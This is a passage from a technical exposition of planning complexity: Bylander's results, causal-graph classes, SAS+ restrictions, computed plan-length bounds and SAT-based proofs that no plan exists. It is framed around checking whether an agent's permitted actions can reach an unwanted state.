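Planning is also easy if every action has one effect and all preconditions are positive, even though the agent may now make facts false. Suppose a plan turns fact p off and then immediately turns fact r on. If p and r are the same fact, the agent can skip turning it off. Otherwise, it can swap the two actions. The action that turns r on only requires certain facts to be true, and they were already true before p was turned off. The action that turns p off also only requires certain facts to be true, and turning r on doesn't make any of them false. Repeating these changes produces a plan in which the agent first turns on every fact it will need and then turns off the ones it doesn't want. Each part takes at most n actions.

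The agent must still be careful about what it turns on. Suppose it can turn on the power at any time. While the power is on, it can start a pump or set off an alarm, and while the pump is running, it can turn the power off. It cannot turn the alarm off. The goal is to have the pump running with the power and the alarm off.

Bylander's algorithm first turns on everything it can, here the power, the pump and the alarm. It then works backwards from the goal to find which of these it could turn off again. It cannot turn off the alarm, so it forbids turning the alarm on and starts again. This time it turns on only the power and the pump, and it can turn the power off, so the answer is yes. In general, each round either finishes or forbids at least one more fact, so there are at most n rounds. For m actions, Bylander bounds the total work by a multiple of mn³.

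Bylander used this result to explain why the blocks world is easy if the agent doesn't need a shortest plan. The usual description has several effects per action, so it falls into the PSPACE-complete part of the table. Bylander described the same puzzle with facts of the form "block i is not on block j". Moving a block to the table makes one such fact true, and stacking it on another block makes one false. A block has nothing on top when every other block is "not on" it, so all preconditions are positive. Making all the facts true then means putting all the blocks on the table, and making facts false means building the towers that the goal requires.

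The row a problem belongs to can therefore depend on how someone describes it. If each action has one effect and no fact has to be true for one action and false for another, we can make all preconditions positive by renaming facts, for example by replacing "the door is locked" with "the door is unlocked". The problem is then in the easy row. (We can ignore a precondition that only requires that the action's own effect hasn't happened yet.) The switch row doesn't meet this condition because of switch 1, and neither does the 3SAT translation, where T(i) must be true to satisfy some clauses but false to choose "false".

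Using separate facts for "on" and "off" doesn't avoid the problem. All preconditions can then be positive, but every flip has two effects, because it makes one fact true and the other false.

### One effect and only a few preconditions

Bylander left open the complexity of planning when every action has one effect and at most k preconditions, for some fixed k. He showed only that deciding whether a plan exists is NP-hard and in PSPACE. He speculated that these problems fall "in a regular way" into the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that begins with P and NP and lies inside PSPACE. If he was right, fixing k would make planning easier than it is in general.

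Jonsson and colleagues disproved this, assuming that PSPACE is larger than the polynomial hierarchy. They showed that plan existence is PSPACE-complete for k = 2. The same is true for every larger k, because a list that satisfies a limit of two preconditions also satisfies any higher limit.

Their proof translates quantified Boolean formulas, which make claims such as "for every value of x₁, there is a value of x₂ for which all these clauses hold". Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The difficult part is to force the agent to try both values of a variable like x₁, since it would prefer to try only the one that works. For this they built a kind of loop. In its simplest form it has five facts, a, b, x, u₁ and u₂, which are all false at the start, and the agent needs to make u₂ true. Any plan has to include these six actions in this order:

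| Action | Preconditions |
|---|---|
| Turn on u₁ | b off, x off |
| Turn on b | a off |
| Turn on a | none |
| Turn on x | a on, b on |
| Turn off b | a on |
| Turn on u₂ | b off, x on, u₁ on |

The agent can turn on u₁ only while x is off and u₂ only while x is on, so x must take both values. The agent can change x only while b is on, and it can turn b on only while a is off. Once a is on, nothing inside the loop turns it off. After the agent turns b off, it can't turn b back on, so x keeps its value.

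Jonsson and colleagues then nest the loops, adding actions that reset an inner loop when the outer variable changes. The agent has to run the whole inner loop once for each value of the outer variable. With n nested loops, the shortest plan has 16 × 2ⁿ − 10n − 16 actions. For 20 loops, which need only about 140 facts, that is 16,777,000 actions. Of the existing planners they tried, the best, LAMA 2011, solved problems with up to four nested loops, for which the shortest plan has 200 actions.

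Some of the actions in these nested loops have more than two preconditions. The researchers reduce the number to two by splitting each long list across several actions linked by extra facts. To check b, x and u₁, for example, the agent checks one of them, makes a fact true to record this, and then checks the next. Bylander split the steps of a Turing machine in much the same way.

This trick cannot be used when actions have one precondition and one effect, and the complexity of that case is still unknown. The problem is NP-hard, because all the actions in Bylander's 3SAT translation have this form. In the introduction to their 2026 paper, Edelkamp and colleagues credit Jonsson and colleagues with a proof that it is PSPACE-complete, but this is a mistake. The original theorem is about two preconditions, and Edelkamp and colleagues themselves treat the case of one precondition as open.

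In 2024, Edelkamp and Jonsson conjectured that shortest plans in this case have only polynomial length, which would make the problem NP-complete. Part of the evidence is the SAT-solver search for lists with five to seven facts. Finding its maximum of 39 actions for six facts took about two weeks on one processor core.

For larger numbers of facts, the evidence comes from particular families of action lists. In one family from the 2024 work, the length of the shortest plan grows roughly quadratically, from 30 actions for six facts to 165 for sixteen. A different family requires slightly longer plans, with 176 actions for sixteen facts, where the general bound is 65,535. Nobody has shown that these families are close to the worst case.

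There is also reason to expect short plans when each action has one precondition and one effect. Such an action can change the state in a quarter of all states, those where the precondition holds and the effect isn't yet true. In a row of 20 switches, the action that turns on the last switch works in only one state out of about a million. The shortest plan can be very long only if there are no shortcuts, and actions that work in many states tend to create shortcuts.

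Edelkamp and colleagues used this idea to prove a much weaker bound. For n facts, where n is at least 16, and under a mild condition on the actions that affect each fact, a shortest plan has at most 3 × 2ⁿ⁻² actions. The bound still grows exponentially. For 20 facts it is 786,432, compared with 1,048,575 in general. They also asked the language model DeepSeek to complete the proof. It produced an argument for a bound proportional to n³, which did not convince them. One step limits the height of a certain tree, but a four-fact example in their own paper exceeds that limit.

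All this concerns goals that fix many facts at once. Edelkamp and colleagues consider only goals that specify the whole state. If the bad state is a single fact, the backwards search shows that the agent can either reach it within n actions or not reach it at all, so the open problem doesn't affect this case.

### Mistakes in classifying an agent

One mistake in the list of actions can put an agent in the wrong row of the table, and the most dangerous mistake is probably to miss a negative effect. Suppose someone models 40 switches but lists only the actions that turn switches on. Every action is then add-only, so no shortest plan has more than 40 actions. In this model, the agent can turn on switch 1 and then switch 2, but never switch 3, because that requires switch 1 to be off. The model has only three reachable states, and the valve connected to switch 40 is closed in all of them. The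 real switches can also be turned off, so the agent can reach all 2⁴⁰ states and open the valve.

Negative preconditions are easy to overlook because they often come from safety rules, such as "The agent may not approve a payment that it has requested." Adding such a rule never lets the agent achieve anything new, but if its actions only add facts, the rule can move the planning problem from P to NP-complete. The restricted agent is no more dangerous than before, but it may be harder to establish exactly what it can do.

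The number of goals matters most for lists with one precondition per action. If the bad state is that all forty backups are gone, the goal consists of forty facts. For a list with 100 facts, the backwards search might have to consider about 10⁴⁰ sets of conditions. Defining a new fact, "all backups are gone", and using it as the only goal doesn't help, because the action that makes it true would need forty preconditions, which exceeds the limit of one per action.

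A correct "no" can also mislead, because it means only that the agent can't achieve all the goals together. An agent that can't delete all forty backups may still be able to delete thirty-nine. Finding the largest number of goals an agent can achieve is a separate problem. *Inapproximability of STRIPS Planning* (Tan and Grastien, 2026) studies it for several of Bylander's rows. For add-only actions with one precondition and one effect, the paper shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can always achieve more than seven eighths of the possible maximum, unless P = NP.

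A similar limit holds for actions with positive preconditions and one effect. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists, but if none does, working out how close the agent can get to the goal is NP-hard, even approximately. In the construction that proves this, all facts start true and the goal is to make them all false. The agent can make a fact false only while certain related facts, at most three, are still true, so making one fact false may prevent it from making others false.

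## Restricting how actions depend on one another

Limiting the form of individual actions rarely makes planning easy, because an agent can split a complicated step into several simple ones. Another approach is to restrict the set of actions as a whole, for example by forbidding any two actions from requiring opposite positions of the same switch. Checking such a restriction involves comparing actions with one another, but is still quick.

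### Variables with several values

Much of the work on such rules uses SAS+, the language that Bäckström and Nebel studied. A state in SAS+ gives each variable one value from a finite list. For example, a single variable for the van's location replaces the separate facts "the van is at the depot" and "the van is at the shop". SAS+ also separates preconditions on variables that an action changes from preconditions on variables that it does not change.

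Bäckström and Nebel's example is a coffee machine. Brewing changes the filter from fresh to used and the cup from empty to espresso. It also requires high steam pressure, which it leaves unchanged. The paper examines four restrictions:

- P (post-unique): at most one action sets a given variable to a given value.
- U (unary): each action changes exactly one variable.
- B (binary): each variable has exactly two values.
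- S (single-valued): actions that require a variable to have some value, without changing it, all require the same value.

The coffee machine meets P and S. For example, only one action puts fresh coffee in the filter, and no action requires low pressure. It fails U because brewing changes both the filter and the cup, and it fails B because the filter can also be empty.

The table gives results for the most informative combinations. "Exponential" means that every method takes exponential time on some problems, because the plan can be exponentially long.

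| Restrictions | Plan existence | Producing any plan | Producing a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, U and S | P | polynomial | polynomial |
| U and S | P | polynomial | NP-hard |
| P, U and B | left open in 1995 | exponential | exponential |
| P, B and S | left open in 1995 | exponential | exponential |
| U and B | PSPACE-complete | exponential | exponential |
| B and S | PSPACE-complete | exponential | exponential |

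Adding B to the restrictions in either of the first two rows does not change the result. U and S together keep plans short because other actions need only one value of each variable. A shortest plan moves the variable to that value at most once, leaves it there for as long as other actions need it, and then moves it to its goal value. Bylander's easy case of positive preconditions and one effect works in much the same way, and Bäckström and Nebel's algorithm generalises his.

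The keys-and-rooms puzzle belongs in the second row of the table. It meets U, B and S but not P, because several keys can open the same room. If each room had only one key, the puzzle would also meet P and there would be nothing to choose. The row of switches meets P, U and B but not S, because different flips require different positions of switch 1.

Brafman and Domshlak (2003), in *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators*, considered such restrictions very strict and thought reasonable domains that satisfy them were hard to find. They instead studied which variables depend on which others.

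### The causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from p to q if some action that changes q has a precondition on p. If an action changes both p and q, there are arrows in both directions. The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows pointing to it.

Suppose a van starts at a depot with two parcels on board. The agent has to deliver both to a shop, using six actions:

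| Action | What it changes | What it requires and leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | gate: closed to open | nothing |
| Unlock the door | door: locked to unlocked | nothing |
| Drive to the shop | van: depot to shop | gate open |
| Drive back | van: shop to depot | gate open |
| Unload parcel 1 | parcel 1: in the van to in the shop | van at shop, door unlocked |
| Unload parcel 2 | parcel 2: in the van to in the shop | van at shop, door unlocked |

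Each requirement in the last column gives an arrow to the variable in the middle column:

```
gate → van
van  → parcel 1, parcel 2
door → parcel 1, parcel 2
```

In the switch row, flipping a switch depends on the positions of all the earlier ones. For four switches the graph is:

```
switch 1 → switch 2, switch 3, switch 4
switch 2 → switch 3, switch 4
switch 3 → switch 4
```

Causal graphs often resemble the wiring of a physical system. Brafman and Domshlak give an example based on the main engine of the Cassini spacecraft, in which two switches control a valve driver and the driver controls a valve. A safety unit shared by several valves must indicate "safe" before any of them can open. The graph's arrows run from the switches to the drivers, and from the drivers and the safety unit to the valves.

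### Which shapes make planning easy

Brafman and Domshlak assumed that every variable has two values and every action changes only one variable. They began with how often a plan needs to change each variable. If a plan has no unnecessary actions, each change either prepares for a change further along the arrows or gives the variable its goal value. One change at the end of the graph can therefore require many changes near the beginning only if many paths connect them.

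Planning is easiest when the graph is a polytree, where only one route connects any two variables even if we ignore the direction of the arrows. A variable's parents then have no influence on one another, so the agent can change them in any order. The algorithm starts with the variables that have no parents and follows the arrows. For each variable, it works out the longest series of changes that the agent could need and can carry out, given the series it found for the parents.

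The order in which a variable's parents change can affect how many times the variable itself can change. Suppose a lamp has two parents, switches u and w, and all three are off. The agent can turn the lamp on only while u is off and w is on, and can turn it off only while u and w are in the same position. It can turn u on but never off, and it can turn w on, off and on again. If it leaves u alone, it can turn the lamp on, off and on again as w changes. If it turns u on just after the lamp first comes on, it can turn the lamp off but never on again.

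The algorithm finds the best order by looking for a longest path in an auxiliary graph, which avoids trying every order. For n variables with at most k parents each, its running time is at most proportional to n²ᵏ⁺³ × 2²ᵏ⁺². With at most two parents, the bound grows steeply, as 64n⁷. Because the exponent depends on k, the algorithm is polynomial only if the number of parents has a fixed limit.

Brafman and Domshlak did not know whether planning stays easy for polytrees without such a limit. Giménez and Jonsson (2008), in *The Complexity of Planning Problems With Simple Causal Graphs*, proved that plan existence is NP-complete in that case. Their construction includes a chain of variables that are all off at the start. The agent can change each variable after the first only to match the one before it. The goal is for the variables to alternate between on and off, with the first and last on.

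With three variables, the agent must turn the first variable on twice, because it has to pass "on" down the chain to the third, then "off" to the second, and then turn the first on again. With 2c − 1 variables, it must turn the first on at least c times. The rest of the construction translates a 3SAT formula with c clauses, so that the agent can turn the first variable on once for each clause that its chosen values satisfy. It can therefore reach the goal only if it can satisfy every clause. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, the first variable in the chain has 600 parents.

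Limiting the number of parents is not enough to make planning tractable if the graph is not a polytree. Brafman and Domshlak proved that plan existence is NP-complete for acyclic graphs with at most one directed path between any two variables, even if no variable has more than six parents. Plans in this class still have polynomial length, as do plans for acyclic graphs with at most polynomially many directed paths between any two variables. In the switch row, the number of paths from the first switch to the last doubles with each switch added, from four paths with four switches to about 275 billion with 40.

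The next table summarises the results for two-valued variables and one-effect actions. Its last two rows rely on later work by Jonsson and colleagues and on Bylander's result for one-effect actions.

| Shape of the causal graph | Plan existence | Length of shortest plans |
|---|---|---|
| Polytree, fixed limit on parents | P | polynomial |
| Polytree, any number of parents | NP-complete | polynomial |
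| Acyclic, at most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Acyclic, polynomially many directed paths between any two variables | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Any acyclic graph | PSPACE-complete | can be exponential |
| Any graph | PSPACE-complete | can be exponential |

These results can fail if variables have more than two values. In a chain, each variable depends only on the one before it, so planning is easy with two values. With more values, shortest plans can be exponentially long, and Giménez and Jonsson proved that plan existence is NP-hard. In their proof, a plan first sets each variable to "true" or "false", then uses the variable's remaining values to carry information down the chain about which clauses the chosen values satisfy. *A Refined View of Causal Graphs and Component Sizes* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2013) reports that five values per variable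 are enough for NP-hardness.

Even when variables have many values, planning is in P if the graph falls into separate pieces with no arrows between them and no piece exceeds a fixed number of variables. The arrows within each piece can form any pattern. Bäckström and Jonsson credit this result to Chen and Giménez. For example, 100 pieces of five two-valued variables have 2⁵⁰⁰ states together, but an algorithm can search each piece separately and look at no more than 3,200. Chen and Giménez also showed that, under an unproved assumption from parameterised complexity theory, no other restriction on the graph alone makes planning easy when variables can have any number of values.

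### How little an acyclic graph guarantees

Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general. *When Acyclicity Is Not Enough*, by Jonsson, Jonsson and Lööw, proves that it remains PSPACE-complete when the causal graph has no cycles, even if actions have at most two preconditions. Acyclic graphs therefore don't make planning easier in the worst case, although the paper reports that researchers generally believed they did.

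The proof uses the nested loops described earlier, in which the agent must run an inner loop once for each value of an outer variable. Jonsson and colleagues divide the outer loop in two to avoid a cycle in the graph, which would otherwise seem necessary because the outer loop has to reset the inner one and cannot advance until the inner one finishes. Arrows run from the facts that control the outer loop (a, b and x) to the inner loop, and from there to the facts that record the outer loop's progress (u₁ and u₂). The agent can set u₁ and u₂ only if it has run the inner loop for the current value of x.

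They also found two extra conditions that make acyclic planning easier. One requires each fact either to change in only one direction or to be reversible under the same preconditions on other facts. Deciding whether a plan exists is then NP-complete. The loops don't meet this condition, because the agent can turn b on only while a is off and turn b off only while a is on.

The other condition is that, for every variable, there are actions leading from each of its values to every other, in one or more steps, whatever else those actions require. If the graph is also acyclic, the agent can reach every state, so plan existence is in P. This is a problem for anyone hoping to keep the agent out of some state.

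This can be proved by building up the graph one variable at a time, each time adding a variable that none of the earlier ones depends on. A single variable on its own causes no problem. If the agent can put the earlier variables into any combination of values, it can meet the preconditions of each action that moves the new variable towards its goal value. It can then set the earlier variables to their goal values without disturbing the new one.

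The switch row meets the condition because the agent can turn every switch on and off. Long lists of preconditions slow the agent down but don't put any state out of its reach. Deciding whether the agent can reach a state within k actions is still PSPACE-complete for this class in general.

Using only reversible actions can therefore conflict with limiting which states an agent can reach. Brafman and Domshlak describe Burton, a planner for NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft, which used only reversible actions because it chose one action at a time and might otherwise have led the spacecraft into a dead end. That was sensible for a spacecraft that had to keep working, but in an agent with an acyclic causal graph, a bad state can be unreachable only if at least one variable cannot move freely between its values.

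### Classifying the delivery task

To classify an agent's actions, we list the variables, draw arrows between them, identify the shape of the graph and look up the complexity result for that shape. Giménez and Jonsson show that when each action has only one effect, drawing the graph takes time at most proportional to the number of actions times the number of variables.

The delivery graph has no directed cycle, but it is not a polytree, because the van, parcel 1, the door and parcel 2 form a ring if we ignore the directions of the arrows. It has at most one directed path between any two variables, which puts the task in a class where plan existence is NP-complete. With only one parcel, the graph would be a polytree in which no variable has more than two parents.

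The task is easy. The agent opens the gate, unlocks the door, drives to the shop and unloads both parcels, which takes five actions. It would be just as simple with 50 parcels. We can't tell this from the shape of the graph, but we can from Bäckström and Nebel's restrictions. The list of actions meets P, U, B and S, so we can find even a shortest plan in polynomial time. A list of actions belongs to every class whose conditions it meets, and we can use whichever class gives the best guarantee.

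Now suppose someone adds an action for closing the gate that is allowed only while the van is at the depot. This adds an arrow from the van to the gate. The graph already had an arrow from the gate to the van, so it now has a cycle, and none of the results for acyclic graphs apply. The list also fails S, because unloading requires the van to be at the shop and closing the gate requires it to be at the depot. It still meets P, U and B, but the shortest plans for problems in that class can be exponentially long.

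The delivery task is hardly any harder than before, because its five two-valued variables allow at most 32 states, which a program can search immediately. But if the list grows to cover dozens of vans and gates that depend on one another in both directions, these theorems no longer rule out very long plans or very slow checks.

An action can have this effect even if it doesn't let the agent reach any new state. Suppose that instead of closing the gate, the new action unloads both parcels at once, which the agent can already do in two steps. The action changes two variables, so it creates arrows in both directions between the parcels, and the list no longer meets P or U. It still meets B and S, but plan existence under those two restrictions is PSPACE-complete in general.

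Bäckström and Jonsson warn against reading too much into such classifications, because planning can be NP-hard for a class of graphs even when a particular family of problems with those graphs is easy. They suggest that the shape of the graph alone is often of limited value, and that useful results may also need other information, such as how many values each variable has.

### Changing the class by changing the description

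A task's causal graph depends on how the task is described. In the delivery example, the van's location is a single variable. A STRIPS description might instead use two facts, "the van is at the depot" and "the van is at the shop". Driving then makes one true and the other false, so the graph has arrows in both directions between them. These arrows form a cycle, although the van can do the same things as before.

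A planner can sometimes remove such cycles. Bäckström and Jonsson describe how Fast Downward, a widely used planning program, translates true-or-false facts into variables with several values. It then deletes selected arrows until the graph is acyclic and uses the result to estimate how far a state is from the goal. The translation preserves the task, but each deleted arrow was a real dependency, so a classification based on the reduced graph applies to a simpler agent than the original. Whether cycles appear also depends on how the graph is defined, and some researchers use a looser definition under which actions with two effects don't always create them.

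Changing the description can also make the actions meet one restriction and fail another without any real gain. When Bäckström and Nebel describe each switch with separate variables for "on" and "off", the switch row meets S. But it then fails U, its graph has cycles, and the shortest plan is as long as before.

In the extreme case, we could treat the whole row as a single variable with one value for each state. The graph would then be a single node with no arrows, the simplest possible graph. However, describing 40 switches this way takes about 1.1 trillion values, and an algorithm that is fast relative to the size of that description would still have to go through them all.

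An agent's planning task is easy if it can be translated in polynomial time into a description in which it is easy to solve, and the resulting plan can be translated back in polynomial time. So it is risky to conclude that a task is hard from a graph with many cycles, because a better choice of variables might remove them.

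## Computing a bound on plan length for a given agent

A complexity class describes the hardest lists of actions that meet some restriction, and a particular agent's list may be far from the hardest. If we have the list, we can try to compute a number N such that the agent can get from any state to any other state it can reach from there in at most N actions. For n facts, 2ⁿ − 1 is always such a number, but it is usually too large to be useful. The methods in this section are ways to find smaller ones. They use only the actions, not the initial state or the goal, so the same N covers every bad state, including any identified later. Like the general bound, N applies only to shortest plans, so the agent may still take more than N actions.

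### The diameter and the recurrence diameter

The smallest possible N is the diameter of the state space, which is the length of the longest shortest path from any state to another state the agent can reach from it. A shortest plan is a shortest path from the initial state to the state where it ends, so it can't be longer than the diameter.

The recurrence diameter is the length of the longest path that visits no state twice. It also bounds the length of a shortest plan, because a shortest plan never repeats a state. In *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths*, Abdulaziz and Berger (2021) trace both measures to a 1999 paper by Biere and colleagues on model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software.

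The recurrence diameter is never smaller than the diameter and can be exponentially larger. If an agent can flip any of twenty switches at any time, the diameter is 20, but the recurrence diameter is 1,048,575 because flipping the switches in Gray code order visits every state once. In a switch row of twenty switches, both measures are 1,048,575 because the state space is a single path.

The diameter and the recurrence diameter both take a long time to compute. Even with the whole graph of states written out, exact algorithms for the diameter take more than quadratic time in the number of states, which for twenty switches means over a trillion steps. The recurrence diameter is harder, because finding a longest path without repeats is NP-hard even when the graph is given in full, and the known methods can take time exponential in the number of states. The number of states can be exponential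 in the number of facts, so the running time can be doubly exponential in the number of facts. Five facts give up to 32 states, and 2 to the power of 32 is about four billion, while for ten facts the corresponding figure has 309 digits.

### Bounding the parts and combining them

A more practical approach, called compositional bounding, is to divide the agent's variables into small groups, bound each group separately and combine the results. In *A State-Space Acyclicity Property for Exponentially Tighter Plan Length Bounds*, Abdulaziz, Gretton and Norrish (2017) divide the variables using the causal graph. They put variables that depend on one another in a cycle into the same group, so the dependencies between groups never form a cycle.

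For each group g, the method removes from every action all preconditions and effects that concern variables outside g. This leaves a much smaller system, and b(g) is a bound for that system alone. The combining formula is

N(g) = b(g) × (1 + the sum of N(c) over all groups c that depend directly on g)

and the bound for the whole agent is the sum of N(g) over all groups.

N(g) is an upper bound on the number of actions that change group g in a shortest plan. Suppose the groups that depend on g change m times. These changes divide the plan into at most m + 1 stretches. Within each stretch, only the final values of g's variables matter, and b(g) actions are enough to set them.

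For the switch row, the formula gives the exact plan length. Each switch is its own group with b = 1, and every later switch depends on it. With three switches, N is 1 for the last switch, 1 + 1 = 2 for the middle one and 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for the first. The total is 7, the length of the plan in the earlier table. That plan flips the first switch four times, the middle one twice and the last one once, matching the values of N. If each switch depended only on the one just before it, N would be 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the bound for twenty switches would be 210 instead of 1,048,575.

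### Which measures the formula accepts

Using the diameter for b can give a result that is too small, even though the diameter is the smallest bound for each part. *Formally Verified Algorithms for Upper-Bounding State Space Diameters*, by Abdulaziz, Norrish and Gretton, gives an example that amounts to a machine with four positions and a mode that no action can change. In fast mode, the agent can jump from any position to any other in one action. In slow mode, it must go through the positions in order, which takes three actions from the first to the last.

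When the method is applied to the positions alone, it removes the preconditions about the mode, so the fast jumps always seem possible and the diameter is 1. The mode never changes, so it adds nothing to the bound. The formula therefore gives a bound of 1, although the agent may need three actions. The recurrence diameter of the positions is 3, which gives a correct bound.

The mistake is to replace one sequence of actions with a different one, which may need preconditions that the method has removed. Deleting actions from a plan that already works avoids this problem. Abdulaziz and colleagues therefore defined the sublist diameter, which is the largest number of actions that can remain in a sequence after as many as possible are deleted without changing the state it ends in. The formula is valid for this measure and for any larger one.

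| Measure, from smallest to largest | Definition | Valid for b? |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | longest of the shortest paths | no |
| Sublist diameter | most actions that can remain after deleting all we can | yes |
| Recurrence diameter | longest path that repeats no state | yes |
| Traversal diameter | most different states that one path can visit, minus one | yes |
| State count | number of states, minus one | yes |

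The traversal diameter allows a path to return to states it has already visited. Computing it takes time proportional to the size of the state space, which is far less time than the recurrence diameter takes.

Abdulaziz and colleagues checked their proof of the formula with HOL4, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument, and found many mistakes in their own earlier work and in the literature. The step that puts the shortened sequence for one group back into the full plan took 1,300 lines. *Upper Bounding Diameters of State Spaces of Factored Transition Systems* (Kurz and Abdulaziz, 2026) provides a version of the proof for Isabelle, another such program.

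### A cart with k parcels

Suppose a cart moves along a row of four places and has to deliver k parcels. Each parcel goes from waiting to loaded to delivered and never back. The cart can hold any number of parcels and can move regardless of the parcels' states, so the causal graph has an arrow from the cart to each parcel and no other arrows.

Each parcel changes at most twice, so a plan contains at most 2k parcel actions. Before, between and after them there are at most 2k + 1 stretches in which only the cart moves. The cart never needs more than three moves to get from one place to another, so a shortest plan has at most

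3(2k + 1) + 2k = 8k + 3

actions. For ten parcels, this is 83. The agent has 4 × 3¹⁰ = 236,196 states, so counting states gives a bound of 236,195.

The true maximum is lower still. The cart can go to the nearer end of the row in at most one move, travel to the other end and back in six, and deliver every parcel on the way. It may then need up to three more moves to reach its goal location. With the 20 parcel actions, the total is at most 30 actions. The formula gives 83 because it allows for a separate trip before every parcel action, although one trip can serve many parcels.

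Now suppose the agent can load a delivered parcel again. The first step of the argument fails, because a plan can contain any number of parcel actions and therefore any number of stretches. But the bound on shortest plans still holds, because nothing depends on a parcel. If the agent loads a delivered parcel and then delivers it again, it can leave out both actions without affecting the rest of the plan. The longest path for one parcel that repeats no state still has two actions, so b in the formula is still 2.

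This remains true even if the agent can put a parcel down at any of the four places. A parcel then has five positions, counting the cart, but it can move between places only in the cart. A path that repeats no position therefore has at most two actions, and the bound for ten parcels is still 83. With the traversal diameter, b is 4, because a parcel can visit all five positions if it may return to the cart. The bound rises to 16k + 3, or 163.

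The method does much worse if the cart can hold only one parcel. Loading a parcel then requires an empty cart and changes both the parcel's location and the cart's free space, so all the parcels and the free space depend on one another and form a single group. With ten parcels, the recurrence diameter of this group is at least 2,046, because the agent could move the parcels between two of the places in Gray code order, with two actions per step. The formula then gives a bound of at least 8,187.

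But 83 actions are still enough. The agent can deliver the parcels one at a time, using at most three moves to fetch each one, three to carry it, and two actions to load and unload it, and then move the cart to its final place. A large computed bound is therefore not evidence that an agent's plans are long.

### Results on planning benchmarks

Abdulaziz and Berger tested whether using the recurrence diameter for the parts gives useful bounds on realistic problems. They used problems from past planning competitions and some modified ones, and allowed 20 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each. Their first method, which wrote out the state space of each part before calling a solver, produced a bound for fewer than 0.1% of the problems.

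Their second method avoids writing out the state space. They use a solver to check whether there is a path of k actions that passes through k + 1 different states, starting with k = 1 and increasing k until no such path exists. When a path exists, the solver only has to find one, often after exploring few states. It has to rule out every path only for the final value of k. Even so, the largest recurrence diameter they computed in any experiment was 93.

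They then used each bound as the horizon (the number of steps considered) for MP, a planner that searches for plans with a SAT solver. The table adds up their results for 3,230 problems of 20 kinds.

| Measure used for the parts | Bounds below one billion | Problems solved by MP |
|---|---|---|
| Traversal diameter | 1,555 | 449 |
| Recurrence diameter | 951 | not reported |
| Recurrence diameter, but only for parts whose traversal diameter exceeds 2 | 1,216 | 509 |
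| Recurrence diameter, but only for parts with at most 50 states and a traversal diameter above 2 | 1,312 | 511 |

Even the measure that was easiest to compute gave a bound below one billion for fewer than half of the problems, and a bound near one billion is of no use to a SAT solver. Selective use of the recurrence diameter produced fewer bounds, but they were tighter, so MP solved about 60 more problems. For 70 problems in NoMystery, a transport domain, the average bound fell from about 10,000 actions to about 2,000. In the blocks world, the recurrence diameter gave a bound for only one problem out of ten, but that bound was 8, whereas the smallest bound from the traversal diameter was about 1,000.

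In some domains, the recurrence diameter took too long to compute. It gave no bounds for problems about lifts, and a bound for only one of the 50 problems in Zeno, an air-travel domain. The traversal diameter gave bounds for all 50, and MP solved 31 of them. The average gain across all problems is modest, but for problems that took more than five seconds, the tighter bounds almost always saved more time than they took to compute.

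### Proving that no plan exists

A SAT-based planner translates the question "is there a plan of at most k actions?" into a logical formula. As *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) describes, the formula has a variable for each fact and each action at each step. Its clauses fix the initial state and the goal and ensure that each step follows from the one before. Any values that make the formula true give a plan. Planners usually try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which works well if a plan exists but can go on forever if none does.

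Given a bound N, a "no" at k = N proves that no plan exists. The general bound is enough in principle, and *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) uses it this way in a complexity proof, where the formula's size is not an obstacle. In practice the size matters a lot. The original delivery problem with ten parcels has 34 facts and 26 actions, so the formula has about 5,000 variables for 83 steps and about 14 million for 236,195 steps.

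Without a bound on plan length, a search that finds no plan up to some depth does not rule out a longer one. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports searches for plans in systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change. For one problem, the search ruled out plans of up to 13 steps but did not finish within 48 hours for greater depths, so a plan of 14 steps could still exist.

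The most striking use of computed bounds so far was probably on the hotel key problem, which Abdulaziz and colleagues studied. Each new guest receives a new key, and its first use changes the lock so that the previous key stops working. Guests never return their old keys. The question is whether any sequence of check-ins and room entries lets a guest into a room that someone else occupies.

The variables for each room depend on one another in a cycle, so the combining formula can separate the rooms but can't divide a room any further. The method instead uses the fact that a lock never goes back to an earlier key. It fixes the lock to one key at a time, bounds the plan length while that key works, and adds these bounds, plus one action for each change of key. With three keys, the total is the sum of three bounds plus two actions.

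They tried 1,000 versions of the hotel, with up to ten rooms, ten guests and ten keys per room. The new method never gave a bound above 990, while the method based on dependencies alone gave bounds below a million for only 285 versions. With these bounds as horizons, MP proved 635 versions safe within an hour each, including one with nine rooms, seven guests and 45 keys. Aidos, which won a competition for proving that problems have no plan, proved 285 safe.

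A proof of this kind is harder to check than a plan, because nobody can confirm it by carrying it out. It relies on the bound, the translation into a formula and the solver all being correct, which is one reason Abdulaziz and colleagues machine-checked their algorithms. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends verified checking to problems in which actions take time. Its procedure computes a range for each numerical variable and gives no verdict if any range is infinite.

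The same kind of search can prove that a plan has the lowest possible cost, which matters when the cost is the time an agent would need to reach a bad state. The sublist and recurrence diameters are safe horizons for this search, because deleting actions from a plan never raises its cost. The diameter is not safe. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (Abdulaziz, 2021) gives an example in which the agent can get from one state to another with a single action that costs 3, or with two actions that cost 1 each. The diameter is 1, so a search up to the diameter would miss the lower-cost plan.

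Abdulaziz starts with any plan and repeatedly searches for a lower-cost one within the bound. When the search finds none, the last plan is optimal. In his tests on 800 problems, this method proved a plan optimal in 116, while an established planner that doesn't need such bounds did so in 223. The established planner failed on 19 of the 116.

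## What composing simple actions changes

An agent that can run scripts can turn any sequence of its permitted actions into a single command. Conversely, a designer can replace one powerful action with several small ones. Either change may move the list of actions to a different row of the complexity tables, even if the agent can still bring about the same outcomes.

### Packaging permitted actions

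A macro is a named sequence of actions that the agent uses as if it were one action. Suppose the agent with the switch row defines a macro that turns on switch 1, turns on switch 2 and then turns off switch 1. If both switches are off at first, the macro turns on switch 2 and leaves switch 1 off. The agent could already reach this state by taking the three actions separately, though no single action on the permitted list would reach it, because the agent can turn on switch 2 only while switch 1 is on.

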